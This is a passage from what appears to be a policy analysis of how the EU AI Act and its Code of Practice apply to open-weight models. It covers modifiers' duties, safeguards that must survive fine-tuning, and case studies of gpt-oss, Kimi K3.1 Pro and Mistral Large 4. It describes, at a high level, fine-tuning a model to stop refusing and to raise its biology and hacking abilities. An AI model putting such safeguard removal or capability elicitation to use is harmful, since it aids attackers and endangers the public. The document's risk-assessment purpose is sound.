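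| Ordinary model; B uses more than a third | Copyright policy; training summary | Copyright policy and training summary for B's own data | Rules for AI systems |
| Model with systemic risk; B uses more than a third | All of Article 53; notification; Article 55; representative if outside the EU | All of Article 53, limited to the modification; notification; Article 55; representative if outside the EU | Rules for AI systems |

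The first row describes most open-weight projects. B's fine-tune uses a tiny share of the original compute, so B can publish it without writing any documents for the AI Office. C gets less information than it would about a closed model, because it has only the usage information and the public summary, which both describe A's model. Nobody has to tell C which insurance documents B used or how the training changed the model's answers.

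In the second row, A owes C full documentation, and C can complain if A does not provide it. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), dated 31 July, accepts complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A complaint about B would achieve little because B has no duties to breach.

In the third row, B becomes a provider but can claim the open-source exemption for its own release. Whether it qualifies depends partly on A's licence. Apache 2.0 lets B choose its own terms, so B could keep the exemption with an open licence or lose it by allowing only non-commercial use. If A had used a licence like Devstral 2's, the revenue limit would apply to every modified version, so B could not qualify and would owe the documentation.

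B would also lose the exemption if its training turned the model into one with systemic risk. A's model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so this would happen if B used more than about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP (59% of A's amount), taking the total past 10^25. B would then be in the same position as the modifier in the fourth row, even though A's own model would still be one without systemic risk.

C's duties are the same in every row because they depend on the product. For example, if C's program talks to customers, C must make sure they know they are dealing with an AI. If the product is high-risk, C also needs a written agreement with the supplier of its model. Osborne, writing before the July 2026 amendments, notes that the Act exempts open-source tools and components from this rule, but not open-source general-purpose models. It is hard to see how A would negotiate such agreements with thousands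 of companies that downloaded its weights, and it is unclear whether C should approach A or B.

### Whether small modifiers are free and risks covered

The European Commission expects its approach to let "the vast majority of developers" build on existing models without excessive burden. That seems right for small modifiers. B has no obligations in the first two rows, and a volunteer might not count as a provider even after a very large modification, because the Act covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity. Models developed for research can also be exempt, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025).

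During the negotiations on the Act, EleutherAI's *Supporting OS in the AIAct* set out the joint position of several companies and nonprofits. They wanted lawmakers to clarify that developing a model collaboratively and putting it in a public repository would not make its developers subject to the Act's requirements. They got part of this. Under Recital 103, publishing in an open repository is not in itself monetisation, so a developer does not lose the exemption by doing it. But publishing can still count as placing the model on the market, which is why an open developer has to write a copyright policy and a training summary.

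Other critics object mainly to companies that call restricted models open-source. In its letter, the Open Source Initiative describes a balance in which developers of truly open AI are exempt and compliance falls on whoever uses their work. The final rules for models are less generous to developers than that. Mislabelling could still upset the balance, because if a company wrongly claims the exemption, C does not get documents it is entitled to and may not realise that it can ask for them. In the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, one participant cites the EU clause in Llama 4 as another reason to stop calling it open-source AI. Moonshot avoids this criticism by describing Kimi K3 only as "open weight", as Willison notes.

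Duan fears that the growing number of modified software licences is creating "a quagmire of legal noncompliance". These licences affect small modifiers more than the AI Act does. A two-person start-up can ignore Article 53 when it fine-tunes a model, but it still has to work out whether a licence's revenue limit applies to a customer's parent company.

The law firm Orrick argues that small modifications can undermine the Act's transparency aims if nobody updates the documentation, since new data can give a model different biases and risks. It thinks responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider. Orrick recommends reporting and audit terms for such cases, but also points out that they could make an open model lose its exemption. The Commission's definition of modification does not allow "other restrictions", and a duty to report every fine-tune appears to be one. A developer of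 an ordinary open model may therefore have to choose between keeping the exemption and knowing what others have done with its weights.

A developer of a model with systemic risk does not face this choice, because it has no exemption to lose. It could require everyone who fine-tunes the weights to report back, and would face no penalty under the AI Act for doing so. The requirement would be hard to enforce. An honest company might comply, but someone who wants to remove the safeguards will ignore the licence, and the developer may never learn who downloaded the file. B's small fine-tune is then A's responsibility alone, and A has to do whatever it can about that risk before it publishes the weights.

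## Assessing systemic risk before model weights are published

The Code assumes that a provider can correct its decisions after release by monitoring how people use the model, adding safeguards when the risk grows and cutting off customers who cause harm. Most of these measures stop working once the weights are public, because the provider cannot take back the copies, it has no logs of their use, and anyone with suitable hardware can retrain them. The assessment before release is therefore close to final for an open-weight model, rather than a first estimate as it is for a model behind an API.

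The Code has no separate set of rules for open-weight models. Signatories have to work out what to do differently for these models by reading provisions spread across the Safety and Security chapter.

### Safeguards that must withstand fine-tuning

Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). The provider must also consider its release strategy, because a safeguard that is good enough for a model offered through an API can be too weak for one that users can download. The measure gives eight examples of safeguards, five of which matter most here.

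| Safeguard | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Stays in effect, but others can train the model on the missing material |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Works only where the provider or a cooperative host runs the model |
| Training the model to refuse | Works for ordinary users; others can remove it cheaply |
| Staged access, including holding back the weights at first | Ends |
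| Safety tools for others to use | Work for those who choose to use them |

Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test its safeguards under the same kinds of attack, and to test them more thoroughly the more its decision depends on them. The provider must also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. Refusal training in an open-weight model almost certainly will. The provider can try to show that a safeguard survives fine-tuning, which is difficult, or it can assume that the safeguard will fail and show that the unprotected model is still acceptable. The second approach needs much less safeguard testing, but the decision then depends almost entirely on tests of what the model can do.

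Appendix 1.3.3 lists release strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk. A provider therefore cannot reuse its analysis for an API unchanged when it later publishes the same weights. The Code counts versions with different safeguards as different versions, even if the weights are identical, and the download lacks any filters the provider runs on its servers. Publishing the weights looks like a deliberate change, so the provider should finish a new assessment first.

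### Remedies that still work after publication

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to release a model only if it has determined the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must ensure that they "are and will remain acceptable" before it proceeds. Most of the remedies in the measure become much less effective once the weights are published.

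| Remedy | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Not releasing the model | Too late for this version; possible for later ones |
| Restricting it through licences or usage rules | May bind new users who obey the licence; a developer cannot revoke Apache 2.0 for existing copies |
| Withdrawing it | Ends downloads from the provider's own page; other copies remain |
| Recalling it | Nearly impossible, since the provider does not know who has a copy |
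| Adding safeguards | Possible in the provider's own API and in new versions; people can keep the old one |
| Assessing the risk again | Still possible, and useful for warning authorities and likely targets |

Withdrawal still has some value. Law-abiding companies would probably stop using the model, and hosting platforms might delete copies on request. The largest models are also hard to run without rented hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter, so most people would have to rent hardware to run it, and Moonshot could ask the main cloud companies not to allow this. These measures would not stop a criminal group with its own servers.

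The words "will remain" are therefore much harder to satisfy for open weights. The provider of an API model can satisfy them partly with a plan to monitor use and add filters later. If an open-weight provider writes in its Model Report that better scaffolding could push the model past its risk tier, it is describing an event it will be unable to do much about, so it would be hard to call the risk acceptable without a very wide safety margin.

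The monitoring duty lasts until the model is retired from the market, but once the weights are public the provider has to rely on outside sources such as forums and user reports. The Code does not settle whether the duty ends if the provider deletes its download page while hundreds of copies stay online. The provider could claim that it does, and the AI Office could reply that the model is still available, although other people now supply it.

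### When the duty to guard the weights ends

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect a model against theft and unauthorised access until they publish its weights or securely delete them. It exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with public weights.

The Code applies such comparisons to individual versions of a model. A developer might keep a version with fewer safeguards or stronger hacking capabilities than the one it publishes. The developer must still protect the unpublished version unless an even more capable model is already public.

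The exemption also means that one company's open release can reduce another company's duties. If Moonshot publishes a model that outperforms a European company's closed model, the European company no longer has to protect its model's weights under this commitment, whether or not Moonshot has signed the Code. It is unclear whether a closed model counts as "inferior" if it is worse at coding but better at biology. Since the commitment concerns the risks from theft, the safest reading is that the public model has to be better in every area that matters for those risks.

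### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss language models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Their study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), is the fullest public example of such an assessment. Developers of other recent open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a version that someone has retrained.

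Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars. This attacker could retrain the model extensively but could not build one like it from scratch. The researchers then used further reinforcement learning to make three altered versions:

- one that almost never refuses but keeps its general abilities;
- one trained to score as high as possible on biology tasks, using a web browser;
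- one trained to solve hacking exercises, using a terminal and a web browser.

They did not try to increase the model's ability to improve AI systems, the third risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. They considered the model far from the relevant threshold and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. OpenAI described the training only in general terms and kept the altered weights private.

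The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and, for biology, the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in both areas. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| | Biology version | Cybersecurity version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the extra training | Large on several tests | Slight, and within the margin of error |
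| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests and worse on the rest; about equal on external tests | Worse on every test |
| Compared with open models | Generally the strongest; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 on external tests | Not compared |
| Compared with people | Better than experts on some question sets; worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human baseline |

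Testing only the released version of a model can mislead, as one of the biology results shows. On a set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the researchers' estimate of expert performance.

In cybersecurity, none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but could easily expose an attacker on a live network.

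These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. According to OpenAI's model card, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered versions did not reach "High" capability either.

METR (2025) reviewed the study's method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth was to set out clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had pre-registered thresholds for biology, but it did not share them, so outsiders could not check how close the altered model had come to them.

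The Code is stricter on this point, because signatories have to show the AI Office their risk tiers. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that providers define these tiers in advance, so that they cannot adjust their risk tolerance to suit a release. But CSET also criticises how little providers have to publish, which might prevent people outside the AI Office from seeing the tiers.

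### How far the study would satisfy Appendix 3.2

OpenAI designed the study around its own framework rather than the Code. By the Code's elicitation standard, the study accounts well for misuse actors but less well for software that others may add.

| Element of Appendix 3.2 | What the study covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Matching misuse actors | A skilled attacker with a seven-figure budget | Better-funded actors; several modifiers in a row |
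| Fine-tuning | Refusal removal and specialist training | Additional pre-training |
| Scaffolding and tools | Browser, terminal and simple scaffolds | Scaffolds that keep long-term notes or delegate work to other agents |
| Test-time compute | Repeated attempts, and votes among several answers | Extended work on one task by a team of agents |

Wallace and colleagues list their simple scaffolds and small training sets as limitations, so the study probably would not fully meet the Code's state-of-the-art standard. It also covers only two of the four risks that every signatory must assess, so loss of control and harmful manipulation would need their own tests.

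The missing scaffolds matter most for the cybersecurity result. The model often failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues saw these as general weaknesses of the model as an agent, which explains why specialist training helped so little. But better scaffolding could reduce these problems after release. The study is therefore good evidence of what fine-tuning could do in 2025, but much weaker evidence of what the same weights could do with agent software available a year later.

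METR also mentions that a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate research and then publish the result, which someone else could misuse. Such a company could have more resources than the attacker in the study, but OpenAI excluded this case from the review. The tests also do not cover other later changes, such as adding image input or merging the model with another one.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

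The open models in OpenAI's comparison are now far behind. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. TechInformed reports that it also failed to take control of the browser component V8 in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. Forkast dates the assessment to 23 July and the publication of the weights to 27 July, which left four days to act on the findings.

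Moonshot announced an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises what the company disclosed about the model's hacking abilities. Moonshot noticed that these abilities grew as it trained the model further, and traced them to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release but kept the general coding tasks.

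The company then had the model write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores from Moonshot's in-house test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
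| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Maier praises the comparison as rare but notes that 81% is still high for an open-weight model. Similarly, OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data in gpt-oss's pre-training, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as a comparable model without that reduction.

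Moonshot's comparison does not show whether someone else could restore the lost ability by training the released model on security material. Under the Code, the careful choice would be to assume they could and compare 90.5%, rather than 81%, with the risk tier. Even 90.5% might be too low, because an attacker could train the model specifically for exploits, which Moonshot had not tried to do.

The difference between K3 and K3.1 Pro is more worrying. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training. Another company with the K3 weights, good training methods and enough hardware could in principle have done something similar. In OpenAI's study, fine-tuning barely improved hacking, but Moonshot's further training more than doubled the score within three months. The two results come from different models and tests,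 and Moonshot may have spent far more than the attacker in OpenAI's study. They still suggest that a small effect in one fine-tuning experiment is weak evidence about what a larger effort could achieve.

Moonshot was not on the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories, so the Code does not bind it. The Act's own duties still apply if Kimi K3 has systemic risk, which is likely for a model of its size. K3.1 Pro would share that status, because Moonshot developed both from one pre-training run.

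### Mistral Large 4 and Amazon Ergo

Mistral, which has signed the full Code, used staged access for Large 4. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'*, reports that the company opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October. Developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities were to test the model in the three weeks between.

Mistral also kept training the model during this period. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the extra training raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Outsiders who tested the preview therefore tested a somewhat weaker model than the one Mistral published. If the model has systemic risk, Mistral had to assess the effect of the extra training before it released the weights. Three weeks contain only 15 business days, fewer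 than the 20 the Code suggests for most evaluations, but Mistral could have started earlier and reused results that still applied.

Franzen's figures allow a rough estimate of whether Large 4 has systemic risk. Mistral trained it for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. These can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At half that speed, the total is

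4,000 × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is well above the threshold. The model would fall below 10^25 only if the chips averaged less than about a fifth of their peak speed. That is possible for a design like this one, which uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. With that many active parameters, the model would need about 34 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Large 4 probably has systemic risk, but the public figures do not prove it.

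Mistral announced the weights as "advancing the frontier of open models in agentic coding and cybersecurity", which is nearly the opposite of Moonshot's approach. The scores Mistral promotes are for the model as released. Tests of fine-tuned versions would belong in the Model Report, which the public may never see.

Amazon has also signed the full Code. It released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. If Ergo is a model with systemic risk, Amazon should have tested the model's safeguards against fine-tuning before releasing the weights. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. This lower score makes Ergo less likely to be among the most advanced models, but the Act's presumption of systemic risk depends on training compute.

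### The argument from marginal risk

Developers of open models often defend a release by comparing it with what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models without substantially advancing them. Moonshot makes the comparison with closed models instead. Maier reports that the company does not want open weights to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that it ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

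Moonshot's comparison with a closed model is weaker than it looks because the closed model's developer can block accounts and filter requests, even though the model may be more capable. An attacker who downloads K3.1 Pro faces neither obstacle. A comparison with other open models is fairer, but it depends on testing them equally well. OpenAI did not retrain the rival models as it had retrained gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

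Small increases in capability can also add up. Suppose a model reaches the risk tier when it completes 50% of a list of attack tasks, and the best open model completes 30%. Four developers publish models in turn, each scoring 5 percentage points higher than the previous best. Each model adds little, but the fourth reaches the tier. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

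The Code accepts comparisons with public models in some places and restricts them in others. Under Commitment 6, the only test is whether a more capable model is already public, even if that model is unsafe. An open-weight developer could reasonably ask why the same logic should not apply to publishing a weaker model. But the drafters applied the stricter test for safe reference models to the reduced assessment duties in Appendix 2. A developer may not learn enough from a rival's public weights alone to meet that test. DeepSeek R1-0528 predates the Code and so could qualify without a full assessment, but it would be little help to a developer whose new model is much stronger. Kimi K3 could qualify only if Moonshot had completed the assessment and sent the AI Office a Model Report.

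The availability of something similar online is therefore not enough on its own under Appendix 2. The AI Office's July 2026 position that marginal-risk clauses are for exceptional circumstances supports this reading.

### How many later changes to test for

The argument for broad testing is that developers cannot add safeguards to weights they have already published, so they have more reason to test for unlikely modifications than developers who can add safeguards later. The Code's precautionary recital supports this view by calling for providers to consider how research and development are likely to progress when they identify risks. Williams and colleagues also note that the risks of later modifications may be greater when the weights are public.

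But an obligation to test everything that someone might plausibly add would have no clear limit, and a cautious company might respond by never publishing weights. That would also have drawbacks for security. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, told Ortiz (*Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, 2026) that companies can build their cyber defences on open weights without fearing that the developer will suddenly discontinue the model. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review.

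Mistral's two months of training come to about 5.8 million chip-hours, or €12 million at the €2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a rate that is probably low for these chips. An attack simulation costing €1 million would add about 8% to that total. Mistral or Amazon could afford this for a flagship model, but a small company that had to repeat it for every release might not be able to.

A reasonable minimum would be for the developer to build and test the most dangerous version of its model that a well-funded attacker could make with current methods, as OpenAI tried to do. This task is bounded and follows fairly directly from the duty to match misuse actors. Stronger scaffolds would improve the test with little extra work, because many are already public. The developer would not have to imitate every product that might contain its model.

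Future methods are harder to account for. The safety margin is supposed to allow for them, but no practical margin would have covered the 48-point gain from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro. If developers had to assume a gain that large for every release, they could publish hardly any capable models.

Staged access is more promising because developers can observe some of the risks they would otherwise have to guess at. In the earlier example, a university group's scaffolding pushed a model past its risk tier three months after release. If the developer had offered only an API for the first six months, it would have discovered the problem while it could still filter requests and withhold the weights. Customers would have had to wait for the weights, and some would have switched to a rival's open model. Three weeks of staged access, as with Large 4, is long enough to find obvious flaws but probably too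 short for others to build much around a new model.
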